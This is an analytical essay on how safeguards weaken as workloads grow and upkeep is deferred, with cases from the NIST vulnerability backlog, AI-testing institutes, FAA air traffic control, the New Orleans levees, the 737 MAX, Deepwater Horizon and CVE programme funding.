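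The analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but 48,200 new records arrived, so the margin was about 0.87. Some of the completed records were probably left over from earlier years, which would make the margin for new records even lower. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year before. If that growth continued, about 64,000 records would arrive over the year, and the analysts would fall about 3,000 short even if they increased their output by another 45%.

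A large backlog formed early in 2024, and NIST never managed to clear it. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. That day, NIST changed what it was trying to do:

- Analysts now give priority to certain records, including flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in critical software. The rest stay in the database without the added details.
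- NIST moved all backlogged records published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".
- It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already provided one.
- It analyses a changed record again only if it learns that the change affects the earlier analysis.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) describes the change as a defeat. A kinder reading is that overworked analysts should start with the flaws most likely to hurt people, and that NIST was open about doing so. NIST has also always put flaws under active attack first, so none of those were in the backlog. Both readings are partly true, but the change reduced the official workload without reducing the number of flaws.

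A chart of "scheduled" work may now look good while a hospital finds no independent severity score for a flaw in its equipment. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites users to request an analysis by email.

AI probably adds to this load, though NIST's figures do not separate flaws found with AI from others, and most of the growth came before 2026. The most dramatic case so far is a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the language. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* credits the discovery to a researcher, Ryan Austin, who was presumably working with AI tools. Eastern Eye's early report, *UK to spend £100m on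 AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, mentioned no successful attacks.

NIST would almost certainly move a flaw of that kind to the front of its queue. The strain fell on the people who had to take sites offline and repair them. The case also shows why a count of reported flaws can mislead. The flaw was there before anyone reported it, and users are safer once the repairs are finished. Discovery raises the load sharply for a few days or weeks and may lower the danger afterwards, if defenders have enough staff to get through that period.

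### Government testing of AI

There is no agreed measure of the load on a body that tests AI. One rough indicator is the length of coding task that AI agents can reliably complete, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at least tripled in a year. Longer tasks also make each test more work. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor explains that testers used to check only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Now they have to examine every step, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way.

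Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release, has had about £66 million a year. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, but AFP doesn't say over what period. Spread over three years, the new money would raise the yearly budget by about 60%. That would cover about two and a half years of growth in the load if it grew 20% a year, but only about five months if it tripled every year.

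AP puts the American counterpart's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed.

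Besides money, the centre has had trouble keeping a director and publishing its work. In April 2026, it lost a new director within days of his arrival, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put an executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. AP found that by November the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

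The centre kept testing models for the government after the June order, so it still had capacity, but outside researchers could no longer check its findings or build on them. Some people told AP that a closer link to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Others feared that officials would soften its conclusions to please the industry, which a budget figure of $10 million would not reveal.

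### Why industry spending is a poor yardstick

Industry spending is a poor guide to how strong an inspectorate needs to be, though critics of small inspectorates often compare their budgets with it. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $35 billion, more than 180 times the IAEA's yearly inspection budget. About $17 billion of the cost was overrun, which created no additional plutonium to guard. The plant is also in a country with nuclear weapons, where the agency has little to do.

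AI spending has the same weakness. A company can spend billions of dollars doubling its data centres to serve more customers with the same model and give testers almost nothing new to test. Conversely, if a cheaper training method let a small laboratory build a model that could help design a pathogen, the required strength would jump while industry spending hardly changed.

Better indicators would measure the work more directly, such as the number of new models with dangerous capabilities, the expert hours needed to test one properly, and the share of models that testers examined before release. These are harder to collect than spending figures, and companies hold much of the information.

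### Why budgets lag behind

The simplest explanation for budgets lagging behind the load is habit. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described officials who take last year's budget as a base and argue over small changes to it. This saves a lot of work and does little harm when the danger stays level. But when the load grows quickly, an increase that looks generous beside last year's budget can be far too small.

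Obernolte's withdrawn amendment shows how uncertainty strengthens the habit. Last year's figure is known, while any estimate of required strength can be disputed. Bargaining also strengthens it. Mayhew and Kirsten (2023) observe in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that the agency's budget is not growing in line with members' demands. One reason, according to Findlay, is that developing countries expect technical assistance to rise roughly in proportion to inspection spending. Anyone who wants more inspectors must therefore also find money for other programmes.

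Public attention can break the habit, but it seldom lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them very confident that something can be done. They gradually realise what a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to a newer problem. Downs thought some effects last, because organisations founded during the alarm often survive it. If the danger keeps growing, however, those organisations need to grow too.

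Downs argued from American politics and did not test his argument statistically. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested a related idea by comparing American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. On these figures, a politician who moved money from relief to preparedness would save the public a great deal but probably lose votes.

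The $15 estimate calls for some caution because governments do not hand out preparedness money at random, and the places that received it may have differed in other ways from those that did not. The finding about voters also fits some of these cases better than others. A family that receives a relief cheque knows who sent it, but hardly any voter knows what the IAEA or the vulnerability database costs. For the IAEA, free-riding seems a more likely explanation. Every country benefits from inspections whether or not it pays on time, and Japan, South Korea and Australia pay promptly while larger contributors delay.

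### Does the British increase fit the pattern?

The timing fits Downs's account well. The government announced the £120 million on 24 October 2026, two days after the website shutdowns and after months of reports about AI agents breaking into outside systems. The money was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

But two days is too short to plan a package of that size, so the PHP flaw can't have been its main cause. In its Budget submission, the trade association techUK had already asked for more money for the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also quotes a forward-looking reason from the Budget text, that "the risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed". Because the institute tests models before their release, this is preparedness spending, which Healy and Malhotra found voters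 do not reward.

Earlier incidents probably made the increase easier to win, though the case for it already existed. They were not enough on their own, since Washington faced the same incidents and its testing centre still had $10 million a year in November. The British budgets of 2028 or 2029 will be the real test of Downs's theory. If the institute's funding has kept growing by then without another scare, that will count strongly against the theory.

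The IAEA is an older example of a body that grew with its load. In the 1970s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged many more countries to accept inspection, and the agency expanded rapidly to carry out the new agreements. Each agreement created a legal duty to inspect, so the agency obtained the money without needing a disaster. Some member states then began to worry that it would grow too large, and in 1985 the Geneva Group recommended zero real growth.

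## Why do maintenance and vigilance decay?

An institution can lose capacity even when its budget keeps up with its workload. Equipment wears out, and people relax about a danger that never seems to arrive. Outsiders rarely notice either loss in time, because an old radar still works on most days and financial accounts don't show that staff have stopped reading incident reports.

### Why repairs wait

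Whoever defers maintenance saves money in this year's accounts, but the cost comes years later, often under a successor, and everyone who relies on the equipment shares it. New works also bring credit that repairs don't, as when a minister cuts the ribbon on a control tower.

Suppose a levee board needs to do $1 million of repairs every year, and each repair it skips costs 10% more for every year it waits, because the damage spreads. A director who skips three years of repairs saves $3 million and leaves a bill of $3.3 million, which looks harmless. After ten years, the board has saved $10 million and owes $15.9 million. Even if it had invested every saved dollar at 3%, it would have only $11.5 million. The levee has also been weaker for ten years, and if the sea has risen, restoring the levee to its original condition will no longer give the same protection.

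Delaying a repair sometimes makes sense. If the cost of a skipped repair grew by 2% a year instead of 10%, the invested savings would more than cover it, and there is little point in overhauling a machine that will be scrapped next year. But neglected damage often gets expensive quickly. Under W. R. de Sitter's "law of fives" (1984), a rule of thumb for concrete structures, the cost multiplies by five at each stage of deterioration that the owner allows.

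### American air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told a House hearing, "We used to be the gold standard of aviation," according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The older record supports him. The NAS Safety Review Team's *Discussion and Recommendations To Address Risk in the National Airspace System* (2023), an independent review for the FAA, reports that the fatality risk in commercial aviation had fallen by 94% since 1997.

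The equipment behind that record was deteriorating. In January 2023, the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed, and the FAA grounded all departing aircraft for about two hours. The agency then rated each of its 138 air traffic systems. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that 51 were unsustainable and another 54 were potentially unsustainable. Of those 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of the airspace.

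According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization*, a system gets the worst rating, "unsustainable", when it has serious shortages of spare parts, too little money for upkeep and little or none for newer technology. The rating does not mean the system is about to fail. Technicians who understood the old equipment have retired. The FAA maintains about 1,257 sets of instruments that guide aircraft on final approach. Most are more than 25 years old, and manufacturers no longer support the most common type.

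GAO singled out 17 systems as especially worrying. Thirteen had replacement projects due to finish between 2030 and 2035, and four had no project at all. One of those four was only two years old, so age wasn't the only reason for concern.

The shortage of money comes partly from the FAA's own budget requests. NATCA, the air traffic controllers' union, estimated that the FAA needed about $4.5 billion for facilities and equipment in 2024. Over the previous decade, the agency had asked for only about $3 billion a year, which Congress always provided. The union has an interest in a high estimate, but the FAA's own figures also show a large shortfall. In *Oral Testimony*, Nolen, then the agency's acting head, reported a $5.3 billion backlog of repairs and renovations and asked for about $511 million to improve facilities. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than ten years, even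 if no new repairs were needed.

The promise of new equipment may have made the neglect easier to justify. In 1982, the FAA published a modernisation plan that would cost about $10 billion and deliver its full benefits by the late 1990s. When a replacement seems only a few years away, spending little on the old system looks sensible each year.

On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia lost radar and radio contact with aircraft heading for Newark airport. Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) reports that the main data line failed and the backup did not take over. PBS News' *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* (2025) describes another 90-second outage on 9 May. The data reached Philadelphia over copper wiring, according to Flying's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*. WHYY's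 *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* reports that when the main line had another problem on 11 May, a software update kept the backup working.

The FAA also added a third line and limited the number of flights. But several controllers had gone on trauma leave after the first outage, so the equipment failure had also reduced staffing. By February 2026, the agency was about 3,500 controllers short of its target, according to CNA's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul management contract worth $1.5 billion*.

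### Catching up on a system that cannot close

In July 2025, Congress provided $12.5 billion for a faster overhaul. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines by May 2026. That is fast for the agency, but it added a danger that the levee example doesn't cover.

On 21 October 2026, a contractor's technician tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November and forced the change through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line. Messages then flooded an old copper backup line. The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reports that 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed 25-year-old routers and disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped flights nationwide for four to five hours. Reuters' *US could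 face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights and 1.5 million affected passengers.

The contractor, L3Harris, blames the failure on an incompatibility between two types of router, but the new router's manufacturer believes it worked as the installer had configured it. On either account, the problem arose where new equipment had to work with old. Decades of postponed repairs had left the FAA to replace much of its network in a hurry while planes kept flying. Two months before the failure, GAO warned that the overhaul had 11,389 separate project schedules and that work at the same site was generally not coordinated.

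The outage drew the kind of attention to air traffic control that Downs described, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then raised his funding request from $30 billion to $50.1 billion. Only about $10 billion of that was for the air traffic control system itself, and much of the rest was for construction, including airport terminals and up to 140 towers. Duffy told senators, "We have to go safe, but we have to go fast," according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*. In WFTV's *Congress skeptical as Trump officials seek $50B for air travel system*, Senator Ted Cruz objects that some of the request has nothing to do with safety.

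### The New Orleans levees

New Orleans' levees are much newer than the FAA's routers, but they also need money long after they are built. The original project gave nobody the authority to raise them later, so the Water Resources Development Act of 2022 provided it. Under the act, the federal government pays 65% of the cost of raising them and local sponsors in Louisiana pay 35%, while ordinary upkeep is a local expense.

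The planned work would cost little each year compared with the $14 billion that Congress spent on the new defences. Spread evenly from 2021 to 2078, the $1.7 billion cost would come to about $30 million a year, or 0.2% of that spending. But the 2022 law only authorizes the work, and Congress has to appropriate the federal share separately.

Local money has been uncertain too. In St. Bernard Parish, which Katrina flooded almost entirely, voters rejected a property tax increase for the levee district in 2014 and again in 2015. By then, a tall new floodwall stood along the edge of the parish, and paying more for it may have seemed unnecessary. A local government also has less reason to maintain its defenses because it pays for all the mowing and patching, while the federal government would probably pay for most of the rebuilding after a disaster.

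### How safe practice drifts

Attention is also harder to maintain because few organisations can measure how careless they have become, whereas an engineer can measure how far a levee has sunk. The gradual loosening of safe practice while nothing bad happens is called drift. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) gives the standard model of it.

Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which together move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People feel cost and workload every day, but they may not discover where the accident boundary is until they cross it. A safety campaign pushes work back from that boundary, but only while somebody keeps the campaign going.

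The model explains how sensible people can cause a disaster through small adjustments that each save a little time or money. But it doesn't provide a way to calculate how fast they drift towards the accident boundary or how far away they still are. It also needs to be extended when the load is growing, because the boundary then moves towards the staff, and even a team that never takes a new shortcut gets closer to it.

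The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven astronauts aboard in January 1986. The designers of the shuttle's booster rockets assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints. In 1981, engineers found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. More rings were damaged on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more ordinary. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The evening before Challenger's last launch, the rocket manufacturer's engineers argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

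Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the organisation's idea of acceptable damage had shifted. This is more worrying than the popular belief that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule, because stricter enforcement would not have helped much. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, criticised officials for claiming a safety factor of three on the grounds that erosion had gone only a third of the way into a ring. This reasoning was especially bad because the designers had expected no erosion at all, so the damage was evidence that they had misjudged the load.

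A regulator can become less vigilant along with the company it oversees. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years. When rust repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, staff changed the filters more often. The owner had also kept postponing a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

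The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. The commission's Inspector General later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The plant then stayed closed for two years.

### Remedies from organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied Navy aircraft carriers, a Californian nuclear plant and the FAA's air traffic control, and called such places high-reliability organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, later described the habits these organisations share. Their staff treat small errors as signs of larger trouble, distrust simple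 explanations, and let the person who knows most take charge in an emergency. Advice from this school of research includes near-miss reporting, drills and giving staff the authority to stop work.

Near-miss reporting has probably helped make aviation safer. Airlines and the FAA pool reports from pilots and controllers, look for patterns and change procedures before someone dies. Fatality risk fell by 94% after this reporting began, but technology and training also improved, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the reports.

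Collecting reports is not enough if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then went through existing records, which nobody had acted on, and counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

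People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. Reporting also needs staff and money to keep working. The Safety Review Team found that shortages of both had reduced the local tracking of near mid-air collisions and delayed the analysis of some events by up to 60 days. The FAA had put its limited staff on directing traffic, which the team considered the right priority, but the longer-term safety work suffered.

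Some of the clearest evidence on drills comes from hospitals. Draycott and colleagues (2006) compared births at a hospital in Bristol before and after its maternity staff began regular emergency training. Brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from about 27 to 14 per 10,000 births. But a later randomised trial in 12 Scottish maternity units found no clear improvement in the condition of newborn babies. Drills may work best where the staff already want them. If so, the benefit would be hard to reproduce by making drills compulsory.

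Authority to stop work lets a junior person halt a dangerous operation without permission. On an aircraft carrier, any sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) ran a programme in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a catheter. Within three months, the median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero, but the programme also changed several other things. When England tried a similar programme, infections also fell in hospitals that had not yet joined, so at least part of the gain there had another cause.

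The outage of November 2026 included one use of this authority and one missed chance to use it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that officials grounded the planes knowing only that the system was overloaded and that its failure would put lives at risk. The decision cost the four biggest airlines an estimated $345 million, and nobody can prove that it prevented a crash. The missed chance came in El Dorado, where the technician continued an installation that had already failed once.

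### Perrow and Sagan's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable, however good people's habits are, in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both.

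The Berkeley group replied with the example of aircraft carriers. Their crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine work, but during intense flight operations whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decisions.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, whose safety record seemed excellent. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes many near accidents behind that record. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for a human intruder, and sabotage alarms went off at airfields across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

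Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Military organisations often hid such incidents or explained them away, so they learned less than the Berkeley school would expect. (He also argued that backups can themselves cause accidents.)

Neither side has decisive evidence. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and had no matched group of unreliable ones, so they couldn't show that the habits caused the reliability. Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will happen but not when, so no number of quiet years can refute it. The events of November 2026 partly fit both accounts. A router in Arkansas disrupted most of the country's high-altitude control centres, as Perrow would expect, but the FAA could reduce its load within minutes by keeping planes on the ground. Levee operators have no such option during a storm, and neither does anyone trying to contain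 an escaped pathogen.

### What a quiet record is worth

A long period without disaster encourages both deferred repairs and drift, because people take it as stronger evidence than it is that the present effort is enough. Suppose a safeguard has gone 30 years without a catastrophe. If the chance of one had been above about 10% every year, there would have been less than a 5% chance of 30 quiet years in a row. By the common 5% standard in statistics, the record therefore rules out only a yearly risk above about 10%.

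A growing load makes the record less informative still. The table assumes that the hazard rate rises in proportion to the load.

| Load over the 30 years | Equivalent quiet years at today's load | Highest yearly chance today that the record doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed constant | 30 | 10% |
| Doubled every ten years | 12.6 | 21% |
| Doubled every two years | 2.9 | 65% |

In the last row, even a century without incident would count for no more than about three years at today's load, because the load was a tiny fraction of that for most of the century. The assumption of proportional growth may also be too optimistic. If the hazard jumps once the margin drops below 1, years spent above 1 are poor evidence of the hazard below it.

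Near misses can reveal more because they happen often enough to count under the present load. The Safety Review Team found no overall increase in air traffic incidents over five years, but it did find an increase in the most serious runway incursions (cases where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be). In November 2023, during what it called the "safest era in aviation history", the team warned that the current level of safety was unsustainable. The collision near Washington happened 14 months later.

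## How do single safeguards fail?

Postponed repairs and careless habits do the most damage when they affect a single-point safeguard, one whose failure alone lets harm through. A list of precautions rarely reveals such a safeguard because it doesn't show which items depend on each other.

### The removal test

A reviewer can find most single safeguards on paper by naming a harm, crossing out one safeguard and asking what else would stop the harm. Another safeguard counts only if it works today, can act in time and doesn't depend on the one crossed out.

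Suppose the owner of the chlorine warehouse lists four safeguards against a leak: a gas sensor, a siren, fans that draw the air through a filter, and a night guard. If the fans fail, the siren still warns the neighbours to go indoors. If the sensor fails, neither the siren nor the fans start. The guard remains, but he sits at the gate and might notice the leak only when he smells it, so at night the warehouse depends on one sensor.

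A safeguard can also fail by doing the wrong thing. For example, a valve that cuts off a patient's oxygen because of a false reading is worse than no valve.

Single-point safeguards fail in five main ways:

- **Breakage.** The only pump in a flooded tunnel burns out.
- **Hidden fault.** A hospital's spare generator has had an empty fuel tank for months, and nobody finds out until the power fails.
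- **Overload.** A sea wall in perfect condition is half a metre too low for the storm.
- **Leaning.** People trust the safeguard and drop other precautions, as when a town builds houses on low ground because it has a levee.
- **Withdrawal.** One decision removes the safeguard's money or powers.

Hidden faults are especially dangerous in equipment that people seldom use. Suppose an emergency device has a 1% chance each month of developing a fault that only a test would reveal. If staff test it every month and repair what they find, it is out of order about 0.5% of the time. With yearly tests, the figure is about 6%. If nobody tests it, it has about a 70% chance of being faulty after ten years.

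### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

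An early design also required an unusually high g-force before MCAS could act, which provided an independent check on the software's input. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the g-force requirement made no sense, and removed the requirement. Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so the software became about four times as powerful when it lost that check.

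Aviation regulators sort failures by their worst likely effect. The usual limits are one per 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, one per 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one per billion for a "catastrophic" one. Under their guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, which is a form of the removal test. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), Boeing therefore didn't have to analyse the failure as rigorously as a more serious one.

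The choice of category greatly changes how often a failure is allowed to happen. A fleet of 350 planes, each flying ten hours a day, would reach 100,000 hours in about a month. Within the limits, the fleet could have a major failure about once a month, but a catastrophic one only once in nearly 800 years.

Boeing's classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In effect, the pilots were the backup, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

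On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The plane had the same problem the day before, but that crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

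The FAA then reminded pilots how to switch off the motor, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing revised the software. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off. The crew switched off the motor that adjusted the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, the automated control system MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

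The sensor was a single point of failure, and Boeing had relied on the pilots without telling them what they might have to correct. The regulator was a weak second check because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the regulator had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The revised software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, but this isn't necessary because the plane can fly safely without MCAS.

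### The blowout preventer at Deepwater Horizon

An oil well needs something to hold back the pressure below it. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was temporarily closing the Macondo well. They misread a test and believed cement had sealed the bottom. Before installing a second cement plug higher up, they began replacing the drilling mud, whose weight had held the oil and gas down, with lighter seawater.

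The only physical barrier left at the Macondo well was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The rig's owner, Transocean, and the oil company, BP, both required two barriers. But they counted an open preventer as one of them, assuming the crew or an emergency system could close it in time.

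The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reconstructs what happened that evening:

1. At about 8:51 p.m., oil and gas began to enter the well. The signs were strong by 9:09, but the crew did not recognise them.
2. At about 9:43, after fluid had reached the rig, the crew closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe. It leaked, probably because the flow had worn the rubber away.
3. At about 9:47, they closed stronger seals called pipe rams, which stopped the flow. But gas already above the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came two minutes later.
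4. A crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button a few minutes after that, with no sign of any effect.

The explosions probably cut the power, communication and hydraulic lines to the seabed. This should have triggered an automatic system that closes the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The system had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either should have been able to close the ram alone.

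The blue pod could not operate because a wiring fault had drained its main battery. In the yellow pod, a crucial valve had two electric coils, each strong enough to open it, but faulty wiring made them work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut if both had power. One of the pod's smaller batteries was probably flat too, so only one coil received power and the valve opened. As the trade magazine Drilling Contractor explains, the two failures cancelled each other out. A technician who replaced the flat battery without fixing the wiring would have disabled the pod.

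The blades therefore probably moved, but could not close fully because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre. The most likely cause was the pressure difference created when the pipe rams sealed the well. If so, the crew's one successful attempt to stop the flow also caused the last resort to fail. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17. According to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*, the spill lasted 87 days.

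The preventer had most of the weaknesses on the list at once. The crew relied on it when they removed the mud, and its emergency controls had hidden faults. Its blades were not rated for the pipe in use at any point in the drilling except the day of the accident. Staff tested the parts needed for daily work every week, but neither American regulations nor industry guidance required a test of the automatic system. The board warned in 2014 that the tests introduced since the accident could still miss the same faults.

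On paper, the system would have passed the removal test, because crossing out one pod would have left the other. The test is only as reliable as the evidence that the remaining safeguard works.

### The shared list of software flaws

A safeguard can also disappear while its equipment still works. With the CVE programme's identifiers, a hospital can tell that a supplier's warning and an alert from its own security scanner refer to the same software flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

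On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned publicly that its funding to run the CVE list of software flaws would lapse the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late that night. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million and its new end date as 16 March 2026.

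Several hundred software companies, researchers and national agencies assign CVE identifiers to software flaws, but the central service that kept their numbering consistent depended on one contract. Without that service, they could still have found and described flaws, but different organisations might have given the same flaw different names.

CISA's account is less dramatic. An official described a "brief renewal delay" caused by a contracting review, and the agency points out that it and its parent department have run the programme for more than 26 years without a lapse. Still, a service that people worldwide rely on had come within hours of losing its funding. Earlier that week, CVE Board members had received a memo about a possible break, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2025).

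The funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, CISA has moved the programme from leftover money to a protected line in its budget. The CVE Board (2026) heard in January that there was no "funding cliff" in March. A member at that meeting asked again to see the contract but did not get it. One source told CSO Online that it was "a mystery contract with a mystery number", so outsiders can't judge how long the money will last or what might end it.

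Attempts to spread the responsibility have gone more slowly:

- Two members of Congress proposed putting the programme into law, with a 15-member board to set its policies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described the plan in June, but it never reached a vote in the full House, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).
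- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has supervised some of the organisations that assign identifiers since November 2025. By August 2026 it had 20 of them, eight taken over from MITRE, as Bada (2026), in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*, reports.
- A private company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of identifiers to use if the numbering stopped.
- CISA has issued a new framework for the programme, the subject of O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. What CISA has issued, CISA can also withdraw.

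CISA welcomes the idea of legal recognition for the programme but worries about detailed rules. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helps oversee the programme, gave the example of a pilot that lets selected AI companies number the flaws their models find. The programme may need AI experts among its leaders, and a law that fixed who could sit on its boards might make it harder to add them. This objection is reasonable for a detailed law, but it doesn't apply to one that only secures funding.

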